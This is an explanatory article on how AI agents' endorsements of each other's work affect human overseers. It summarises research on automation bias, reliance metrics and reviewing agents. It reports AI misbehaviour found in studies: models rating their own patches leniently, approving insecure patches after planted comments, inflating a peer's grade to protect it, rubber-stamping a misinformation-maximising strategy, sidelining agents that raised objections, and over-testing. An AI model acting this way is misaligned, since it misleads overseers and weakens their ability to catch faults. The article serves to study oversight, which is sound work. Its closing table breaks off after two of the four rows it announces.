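# How AI Agents' Trust Assessments of Each Other Shape Human Oversight

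## Who judges whom, and how over-reliance is measured

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. It reads files, runs commands and writes code or text. Organisations now run such agents in groups, and often have one agent check another's work before a person sees it. That person then sees both the work and the checking agent's assessment, and may read the work less closely as a result. Research on whether people in that position check too little long predates language models. Psychologists and engineers studied pilots, plant operators and students in simulated cockpits, and later research on AI advice adopted most of their terms.

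### The roles

On a software team, a coding agent might receive a bug report and write a change to the program. A reviewing agent reads the change, runs the tests and approves it. A person then decides whether to merge the change into the program that customers use. The coding agent is the worker agent, whose work or reliability is being judged. The reviewing agent is the assessor agent, which judges the worker agent and reports its judgement. The person is the overseer, who decides whether the work goes ahead. A favourable report from the assessor agent is an endorsement.

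One agent can endorse another's work in two ways that an overseer can easily confuse. It can approve a single change, or it can vouch for a track record, as in "This coding agent's changes are nearly always sound." The second kind of endorsement can be true and still not help the overseer find the one bad change among the next hundred. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a person's belief about how often the AI is right in general from their belief about whether to follow it in the case at hand, given everything they can see. A statement about the track record bears on the general belief, and an approval bears on the particular one.

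A second opinion is another adviser's answer to the same question, and it can be mistaken for an endorsement. Suppose a second coding agent gets the same bug report and writes its own fix without seeing the worker agent's change. The second fix contains no judgement of the worker agent, and the overseer learns something about the first fix only by comparing the two. The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence, because most experiments have tested second opinions or a single machine's verdict, and very few have had one machine vouch for another.

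### Trust and reliance

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the overseer's behaviour of acting on the machine's output. They connect the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An overseer may therefore trust the reviewing agent but still read every line because company rules require it, or distrust the agent but merge a change anyway because forty are waiting.

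Studies have found a gap between people's trust in automation and their reliance on it. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. High trust on a questionnaire after an endorsement is therefore weak evidence of whether the overseer will press the merge button.

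Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the machine's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They use resolution to mean how finely a person's trust separates better machines from worse ones. An overseer with poor resolution trusts a coding agent that fails once in ten changes about as much as one that fails once in a thousand. Their model also includes reputation and gossip as influences on trust, so it allows for second-hand trust, which rests on another party's report rather than one's own experience of the machine.

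The matching terms for behaviour are over-reliance (accepting a machine's output when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Lee and See illustrate over-reliance with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course and aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

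### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research with NASA on automated cockpits. Lee and See's 2004 review gave a broader account of how trust leads people to rely on automation more or less than they should. Definitions of automation bias still vary. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which makes it a mistake by definition. A narrower definition is more useful here, in which the bias is a tendency to follow automated cues instead of checking for oneself, whether or not a mistake results.

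The bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong cue from the machine, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. At the same time, they watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events over eight trials. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

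The aid gave no announcement for six events. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and people without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave a wrong directive that the gauges or map contradicted. People followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. The same people estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, which is distrust in Lee and See's terms, so blind faith does not explain their errors well.

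In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference in omission or commission errors between people working alone and two-person crews. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference either. Training that described the two errors and how to avoid them lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

The participants were students using a simple warning device, and no machine in the experiment assessed another. Some of the pattern probably carries over to professionals. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports complacency in both experts and novices when several tasks compete for their attention, and concludes that simple practice does not cure it. An overseer who has a queue of changes to review on top of their own job works in roughly those conditions.

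A mistaken approval can lead to either error. The overseer makes an omission error by never looking for a security hole in the change because the reviewing agent did not flag one. Merging a change because it is labelled "approved", even though a failed test is visible on the same page, is a commission error. The remedies may well differ, as they did for Skitka's students.

### First answer, advice, final answer

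To see how advice affects a person's judgement, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have decided without it. The simplest way to find out is the judge-adviser design, which researchers first used to study advice between people. The participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 used this two-step procedure.

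*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures of such reliance. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who starts out right keeps that answer when the advice is wrong. Both are proportions, with an ideal value of 1.

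In a hypothetical set of trials, an overseer reads 20 changes and marks each as sound or faulty. For each change, the overseer then sees the assessor agent's verdict before making a final judgement on it.

| Overseer's first judgement | Assessor agent's verdict | Changes | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | Keeps the right judgement in all 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps the wrong judgement in both |
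| Wrong | Right | 6 | Switches in 4, refuses in 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Holds firm in 3, gives way in 1 |

RAIR is 4 out of 6, or 67%, and the two cases where the overseer rejected correct advice are under-reliance. RSR is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and the one case where the overseer gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice is over-reliance. The overseer finishes with 15 right judgements out of 20, compared with 12 when working alone and 14 for the assessor agent alone.

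Both measures are necessary because either one alone is easy to maximise. An overseer who always adopts the verdict has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never does has the reverse. Simpler counts don't show whether the person switched in the right cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also defines a "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the machine's answer. In the invented trials it is 5 out of 10, which could come from someone who switched in the five best cases or from someone who tossed a coin.

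Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. The experimenters chose 16 reviews, half of which the classifier got wrong, and gave participants no accuracy figure. When participants saw only the classifier's prediction, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, which means people mostly kept their first answer whether it was right or wrong. When the interface also highlighted the words behind the prediction, RAIR rose to about 39% while RSR barely changed. Average trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so the difference in behaviour would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

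More recent figures look worse for human judgement, though they are not directly comparable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. The overall score can therefore improve while people get no better at rejecting bad advice, which is the skill that matters most when a faulty change arrives already approved.

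RAIR and RSR leave out some cases too, including the two changes in the second row of the table, where the overseer was wrong and the verdict confirmed the mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases on purpose because, when all the answers agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on their own judgement. The older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts a wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. Both choices are defensible, but a study of endorsements that reports only RAIR and RSR will miss faulty work that both the overseer and the assessor agent took for sound.

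A larger limitation for the present question is that the design makes people look at the work before they see the advice. An overseer with a real queue may see "approved" first and then not read the work at all. RAIR and RSR measure how much advice changes a view someone has already formed, so they are better suited to commission errors than to omission errors. To test whether an endorsement stops people from looking, experimenters have to show it before or alongside the work, plant some faults, and measure the catch rate, which is the share of faulty items reaching the overseer that the overseer detects. Only 4 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review showed the advice alongside the task. Lay participants were used in 20 of the 22, whereas the overseer of a code change is normally a programmer.

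### When less checking is reasonable

If the catch rate falls or the overseer spends half as long on each change once the reviewing agent is in place, that does not by itself show over-reliance. If the agent approves sound changes more readily than faulty ones, an approved change is less likely to be faulty than an unreviewed one, and an hour spent reading it will on average turn up fewer bugs. It is then reasonable for the overseer to check somewhat less. How much less depends on how often the agent approves faulty changes and how much harm a missed fault would do. If the agent approves everything, its approval carries no information and gives no reason to read less.

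Guo and colleagues formally define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own first judgement. Over-reliance means a level above that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. They argue that the usual definition, which classifies reliance case by case, leads to contradictions. In several published experiments, the human-AI team did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed the AI more. Yet most of the loss came from cases where people accepted wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

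The invented trials show how both can be true. Suppose a careful enough reading of the code would settle all ten disagreements correctly. A rational overseer would then side with the assessor agent six times and make 18 right judgements. The overseer in the table sided with it five times and so under-relied by this standard, even though one of the five was a case of over-reliance in the ordinary sense. This overseer made only 15 right judgements. The best choice of five cases to switch on would have given 17, so one of the three missing judgements was lost by relying too little. The other two were lost by switching in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Urging this overseer to be more suspicious of the assessor agent would therefore address the wrong problem.

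Now suppose that nobody could tell from the code who was right. The best policy would be to adopt the verdict every time, since it is right in six disagreements out of ten. The overseer would still accept the four wrong verdicts, and each would count as over-reliance under the definition above. Accepting a wrong output therefore does not show that the overseer checks too little, because that depends on how the overseer's policy performs across many cases.

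Skitka's cockpit students fit this picture only in part. Those with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events but did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But they could have avoided the extra misses by checking the accurate gauges and map on the same screen. The total also counts every event equally, whereas in software one merged security hole can outweigh a great many correctly approved typo fixes.

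## How AI agents judge each other's reliability

When an overseer reads less of a change because a reviewing agent approved it, the overseer relies on checks the agent may not have made. The agent also has to decide how much to check. Rerunning every test and rereading every line takes time and computing power, and a worker agent with a good record seems to need less checking. Experiments published in 2026 measured how much AI agents check each other, what makes them check more or less, and how often they choose well. No person read the agents' assessments and acted on them in these experiments, so the results don't show how an overseer responds to an endorsement.

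### Paying to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust between agents by charging for checks and counting how many the agents bought. Four agents, A to D, play a series of escape-room games. Each has one simple arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form a password. An agent knows only its own puzzle and answer. For the other three puzzles, it sees a public record of which agents endorse an answer, but not the answer itself.

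In each round an agent can do one of three things:

- It can pass.
- It can pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. If the two answers match, its name joins the first agent's on the record. If they differ, the record shows a rival answer.
- It can volunteer a password. A correct one frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps the unspent ones if it escapes. A name added to the record is a small endorsement, because it means one more agent reached the same answer.

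A, B and C run on the model under test. D follows a script, so Chen could choose the games in which it would answer incorrectly. The others can only infer D's mistakes from rival answers to its puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models check often regardless of their partners, so a raw count of checks would not separate distrust from general caution. Agents in the main version keep a running summary of earlier games, so Chen also ran a memoryless version of each model, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing into the next one. Chen measures trust as the drop in checks from the memoryless version to the one with memory. This measures behaviour, so it is closer to what research on people calls reliance.

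| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

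The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85% when D was always right. The two smaller models cut theirs much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut them at all.

These counts cover checks on every teammate, though, not only on D. In the memoryless games, D's puzzle accounted for 7% of GPT-5.1's checks and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Most of the checks these two models saved must therefore have been on copies of themselves. It would be safer to read the result as trust in a team with a clean record than as trust in one proven partner.

 

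The models went back to checking D more often after it failed. In one schedule, D was right for three games and then wrong for two. Counting only the games in which D was right, Opus 4.6 averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. A single failure in the first game had less consistent effects (see the last column of the table). Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as if it had no memory of D's later good record, while Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than if D had never failed.

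Models also differed in whom they checked after that first-game failure. GPT-5.1 made 48% of its checks on D's puzzle, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models continued to make about a quarter of their checks on D's puzzle, as they would if they checked all four puzzles equally. If assessor agents behave similarly, then after a worker agent makes one bad change, some might check that agent more closely while others divide their attention among all the agents, including those that had done nothing wrong.

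Agents aimed a larger share of their checks at D when its two failures were close together than when they were far apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus 4.6, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks barely changed. Chen suggests that agents carry a compressed story about each partner, and that two failures in a row fit the story "D is unreliable" better than two scattered ones. An agent that only counted failures would treat the two schedules alike, or react more to the one with the more recent failure.

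The explanation is plausible, but Chen did not test it directly, and one result fits it poorly. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus 4.6 aimed only 27% of its checks at D, less than with the scattered failures. The figure is low partly because it includes three games played before any failure. Even so, how early the failures come may matter as much as whether they are clustered.

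Chen also argues that compulsory checking is a poor safety policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, survived least often, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. But the game kills an agent whenever the team hesitates, while delaying a code change another hour for review usually does little harm. The samples are also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each failure schedule. Because D never erred in the reliable condition, skipping checks on it did no harm there. The experiment can show that agents check less as a good record builds up, but not whether they check too little.

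### Checking compared with the best possible policy

An experimenter can say that an agent checks too little or too much only by knowing how much checking would have been best. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which a computer can calculate the best amount exactly. In each, a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it or take over. The instructions state how reliable the partners may be, how that can change and what everything costs.

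One scenario has three jobs, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. For each type, the partner is either good, with a 90% chance of success, or weak, with a 30% chance, and the initial probability that it is good is 70%. The model can delegate each job to the partner for free and see the outcome, or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. Failures cost 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change causes the partner's ability at X to be redrawn, with good and weak equally likely.

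Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The probability that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%, then falls to 72.5% because of the software change. Its chance of success on the third job is then 73.5%, so delegating that job has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the backup's 3.5. If the partner fails the first job, the expected cost is 5.88 by the same calculation, so the backup is better. The result of the Y job doesn't affect this choice, because ability at Y gives no information about ability at X.

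Delegating the first job is therefore useful partly for what it reveals. The expected cost of all three jobs is 6.63 if the model delegates first and 7.54 if it buys the backup first. The general rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected total cost, counting both what it costs now and what the model can expect to pay later, given what it will have learned. In symbols:

Qₜ(h, a) = E[cₜ | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) · Vₜ₊₁(h, a, o)

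Here h is the model's observations and actions so far, a is an action it could take at step t, and cₜ is the cost at that step. The first term is the expected immediate cost. The second term adds up, over each observation o that might follow, the probability of o times V, the lowest expected cost of the remaining steps after o. V is zero after the third decision. The best action has the smallest Q.

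Chu and Huang tested seven models. Qwen3.8 27B made all three decisions optimally in 56.5% of scenarios, the lowest share, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 96.9%, the highest. Qwen scored low partly because the scoring program could not read some of its answers, and each unreadable answer ended its scenario early. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no scenarios this way and still scored only 58.3%. A model can therefore judge almost perfectly on these problems, but a developer can't assume that the model doing the checking will.

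Needless testing was a common mistake. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two contributors before work began, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. Testing was not worth its price in 32 of these. GPT-5.6 Sol never tested in those 32, while the other six models tested between 5 times (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 29 times (Claude Sonnet 5). In one case, six models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce later costs by an average of 0.046.

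Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no value, because no result could have improved the model's later choices. The model still learns about its partner from such a test, which may be why the test looks attractive. An approval that lists many completed checks can also seem thorough to an overseer, even if some of those checks could never have changed the verdict.

Haiku 4.5 also skipped testing in 8 of the 42 scenarios where buying a test was the best choice, and Qwen did so in 5. Counting an agent's checks, as Chen did, is therefore not enough to show how good its judgement is. For example, on seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet 5 bought a useful audit every time one was on offer, but never chose to divide the work in a way that would have revealed the same kind of information.

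Other errors came from overreacting. Chu and Huang gave models pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner. In one pair, the best response was to keep the partner's ordinary contract after a success and switch to one that rewarded performance after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. Both models correctly chose more protection after the failure than after the success, but they bought too much each time.

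Models still made such mistakes about how much to check when they were told exactly how reliable their partner was. Chu and Huang gave two models the correct probabilities at every step in 24 scenarios. Haiku 4.5 corrected six decisions but got five wrong that it had previously got right, while GPT-6 Luna corrected four and got three newly wrong.

These scenarios are simpler than a software team's work. They last three steps, and the instructions list every cost and probability. Each model played each scenario once. A reviewing agent on a software team usually has to guess how often a coding agent fails and how much a missed bug would matter, so it could do worse than the models did here. We can't estimate how much worse from these scores.

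### Track records and wrong peers

An agent that has to guess how reliable a peer is can consider the peer's past performance and its current output. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested which of these kinds of evidence models use. Their agent sees its peers' answers to a question, along with five earlier questions and each peer's answers to them, and then answers the current question itself. The history doesn't mark which answers were right, so the agent has to work that out. The peers' answers serve as second opinions, and whose answer the agent adopts reflects how it judges them.

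The first experiments used two small models, each with about 3 billion parameters, that Zhou and colleagues had trained by rewarding correct final answers. One peer had a record of always being right, and the other of always being wrong. At test time the researchers reversed this on the current question, so the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. An agent that relied on the record would have followed the wrong peer, and its accuracy would have fallen sharply.

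It mostly did not. When the agents could read their peers' reasoning, one model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.2%, on coding problems. The models had learned to judge the answers directly and made little use of who had given them. That served them well in this test, but it is a weakness when a wrong answer comes with a convincing argument and the peer's track record is the only sign that it may be wrong.

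In a second test, both peers were wrong. The same model solved 64.9% of the mathematics problems when it had been trained to work alone. The version trained with peers solved 5.4% when it saw only their answers, and 48.7% when it could also read their reasoning. This is strong conformity, because the model gave up answers that it could probably have found by itself.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the task into two steps. The agent first sees only the history and writes a short assessment of each peer's reliability. It then receives that assessment with the current question and answers, but not the history. Because the first step leaves out the current answers, they can't distract the agent from the history. With an added training reward for naming the reliable peer, the small model reached 100% on both sets of problems when it could read the peers' reasoning.

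Without special training, the larger models DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer out of four at least 85% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 96.7% to 46.7%, far below the 85.6% it scored with no peers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%. The test had just 90 questions, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

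Correcting an agent that ignores track records can make it rely on them too much. An assessor agent that does this may judge correctly that a worker agent is usually reliable, yet still approve its rare faulty change.

### Judging one's own work

Developers often have the same model write a change and then review it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. The researchers compared ratings of the same action and varied only where it appeared, so this effect differs from a model's preference for its own style.

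A chat model receives a conversation as alternating turns from the user and the assistant, which is the model itself. The study compared three arrangements. In the baseline, the user starts a new conversation by showing the model an action and asking for a rating. In the "previous turn" version, the action appears in the assistant's earlier turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it. In the "same turn" version, the model produces the action and rates it in one reply.

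The researchers ran these comparisons on ten models, the newest from August 2025. One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Models wrote patches (proposed changes to the code) and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' tests then determined which patches worked.

The results use AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline. When the model rated its own patches, AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the problem.

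The effects were larger in security tests. The researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as instructions from its maintainers, that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce these effects.

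Telling the model "you wrote this" made little difference. When the patch was in a fresh conversation, ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. The model was lenient when the patch appeared in its own turn, and most lenient when it had really written the patch. Khullar and colleagues compare this to how people tend to defend a course of action once they have started it, but they did not establish what causes it in models.

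Developers can overestimate how well an agent reviews its own work, because they usually test reviewers on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. In the coding tasks, ratings of other models' patches were almost as good in the self-review arrangement as in a fresh conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. A developer who saw that figure would expect the same in use, where the agent reviews its own patches and the true figure is 0.89 or 0.92. If the developer also used the test to set a cut-off for approval, such as a rating of 7 or higher, the agent's inflated ratings would get more of its own faulty patches approved.

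The simplest remedy is to move the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This largely avoids the bias even when the assessor agent and the worker agent run on the same model, though two copies of a model may still miss the same faults. The study used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect over a long working session is unknown. Some combinations of model and task also showed no bias. Overseers still have good reason to ask whether work marked "reviewed" was checked by another agent or only by the agent that produced it.

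Agents can also be lenient toward other agents. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models grading a peer sometimes inflated the grade to protect it, and a later replication found the same tendency.

### Who checks when everyone could

Adding more agents may not solve these problems, even though one could catch what another lets through. Social psychologists have long known that people in a group do less about a problem when others could deal with it, a pattern called diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern among AI agents.

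One study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with the data supplied, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

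The manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

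To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole finished program, noticed that patients would come to harm, and tried to fix the problem. All three were less common in Mythos Preview's teams than when the model worked alone. Agents kept to their own parts of the work, and those that noticed harm often passed the problem on, explained it away or ignored it.

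A statistical analysis estimated how much of the gap these behaviours accounted for. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, it shrank to about 4 points, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the advantage. This is a correlation within the experiment, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the link was much weaker and held consistently for only one model. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis result but at best a partial explanation of the news result.

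Review inside the team is the closest thing in the study to endorsement. In some versions, coders could not finish a part until a reviewer approved it. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling reviewers to test the effect on the whole system and reject anything unsafe.

In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents asked each other for approval before finishing their work. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve, without checking for conflicts with their own work. In one run on the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had already built a more balanced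 version but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference. Shen and colleagues conclude that a reviewer "creates the appearance of oversight without its substance".

In simulated consulting firms in the same study, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but other agents sometimes ignored the objectors and later left them off messages. The final proposal then gave little sign that anyone had objected. An overseer who sees only the finished work and the approvals would not learn of the disagreement.

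These accounts come from reading transcripts, and they show that such failures happen, but not how often. The gap between teams and single agents depends on the model. Shen and colleagues found it in Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, but mostly not in the two OpenAI models they tried. In Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two of three kinds of task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

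Giving one agent responsibility for the whole program worked better than adding reviewers. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager name one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for making sure the complete program met the safety goal and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. When the manager also gave every coder a written statement of the safety requirements, the gain was 32 points. With both changes, the team also came within a few points of the single agent on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

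The written statement seems to have made each coder's own decisions more cautious, but unlike the safety lead, it did not lead agents to test the whole program or notice harm more often. The lead had a duty to examine the combined result and the power to change it, whereas a reviewer could only approve one part or send it back. Reviewers can correctly approve each of eight parts without anyone checking whether the parts are safe together, so an overseer needs to know whether an approval covers one part or the whole program.

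## What an AI endorsement is worth as evidence

An approval that covers the whole change still leaves the overseer to judge how likely the change is to be faulty. The answer depends on how often the worker agent's changes are faulty in the first place, how often the assessor agent approves a faulty change (its false pass rate), and how often it approves a sound one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

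P(faulty | endorsed) = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × s)

Here p is the share of changes that are faulty, f is the false pass rate, and s is the share of sound changes that the assessor agent approves.

### The value of one approval

In an invented batch of 1,000 changes, 100 are faulty. The assessor agent approves 30 of the faulty changes and 855 of the 900 sound ones, so f is 30% and s is 95%. Of the 885 changes it approves, 3.4% are faulty. An approval should therefore lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to 3.4%.

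An approval multiplies the odds of a fault by the ratio of f to s. In this example the ratio is 0.32, so an approval cuts the odds to about a third of what they were. An assessor agent that approved 90% of faulty changes and 90% of sound ones would have a ratio of 1, and its approvals would carry no information.

Real ratios can be close to 1. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review code written by the same ten models. For each model, they took 109 faulty pieces of code it had submitted as finished and paired each with a correct solution the same model had written for the same request. Hidden tests written by the projects' human developers determined which version was faulty. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code, and they could write and run their own tests.

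Claude Opus 5.5 did best, yet it approved 77% of the faulty versions and rejected 8% of the correct ones. If 10% of changes were faulty, its approval would lower the chance of a fault only to 8.5%. GPT-6 Astra approved only 40% of the faulty versions, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones, so its approval would be even weaker evidence. Almost all the reviewers ran tests, but this hardly changed their error rates.

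These were difficult faults, because each author had already tested its code and missed them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) includes a small trial on simpler material, with very different results. A coding agent judged 300 short programs and could run them. It approved none of the 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. In most of the runs where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so some of this success may reflect a readiness to find fault. Still, an approval from that agent on that kind of program would be strong evidence. An overseer can't safely assume that a false pass rate measured for one assessor agent on one kind of work will hold for a different agent or a different kind of work.

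The value of an endorsement also depends on whose work the agent is judging. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, the three GPT reviewers approved 68 to 82% of their own faulty code, compared with 37 to 52% of other models' faulty code. Each review started in a fresh environment with no sign of who wrote the code, so the gap is unlikely to come from the self-attribution bias that appears when a conversation presents work as the model's own. A model that misread a request while writing the code may misread it again while reviewing, but a preference for familiar-looking code would also fit the figures.

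### How far the overseer can relax

Suppose the overseer in the invented example catches 80% of faults when working without an assessor agent, so 20 of the 100 faulty changes slip through. If the assessor agent goes first, it rejects 70 of the 100 faulty changes, and the worker agent repairs those. Only 30 faulty changes then reach the overseer. If the overseer still catches 80%, 6 slip through instead of 20.

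But the overseer may read approved changes less closely. If the catch rate falls to one third, 20 of the 30 slip through, as many as before. Below that, the endorsements have made the outcome worse than having no assessor agent at all. In general, if the overseer alone misses a share m of faults, then

break-even catch rate = 1 − m / f

which here is 1 − 0.2 / 0.3, or one third. If f is smaller than m, the assessor agent alone lets through fewer faults than the overseer alone, and no drop in the catch rate can cancel the benefit.

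The table applies both formulas to four of the measured reviewers, assuming that 10% of changes are faulty and that the overseer working alone catches 80% of the faulty ones. It counts a correct version as approved unless the reviewer rejected it.

| Assessor agent | Faulty work approved | Sound work rejected | Chance of a fault after approval | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30% | 5% | 3.4% | 33% |
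| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 8.5% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 9.5% | 78% |
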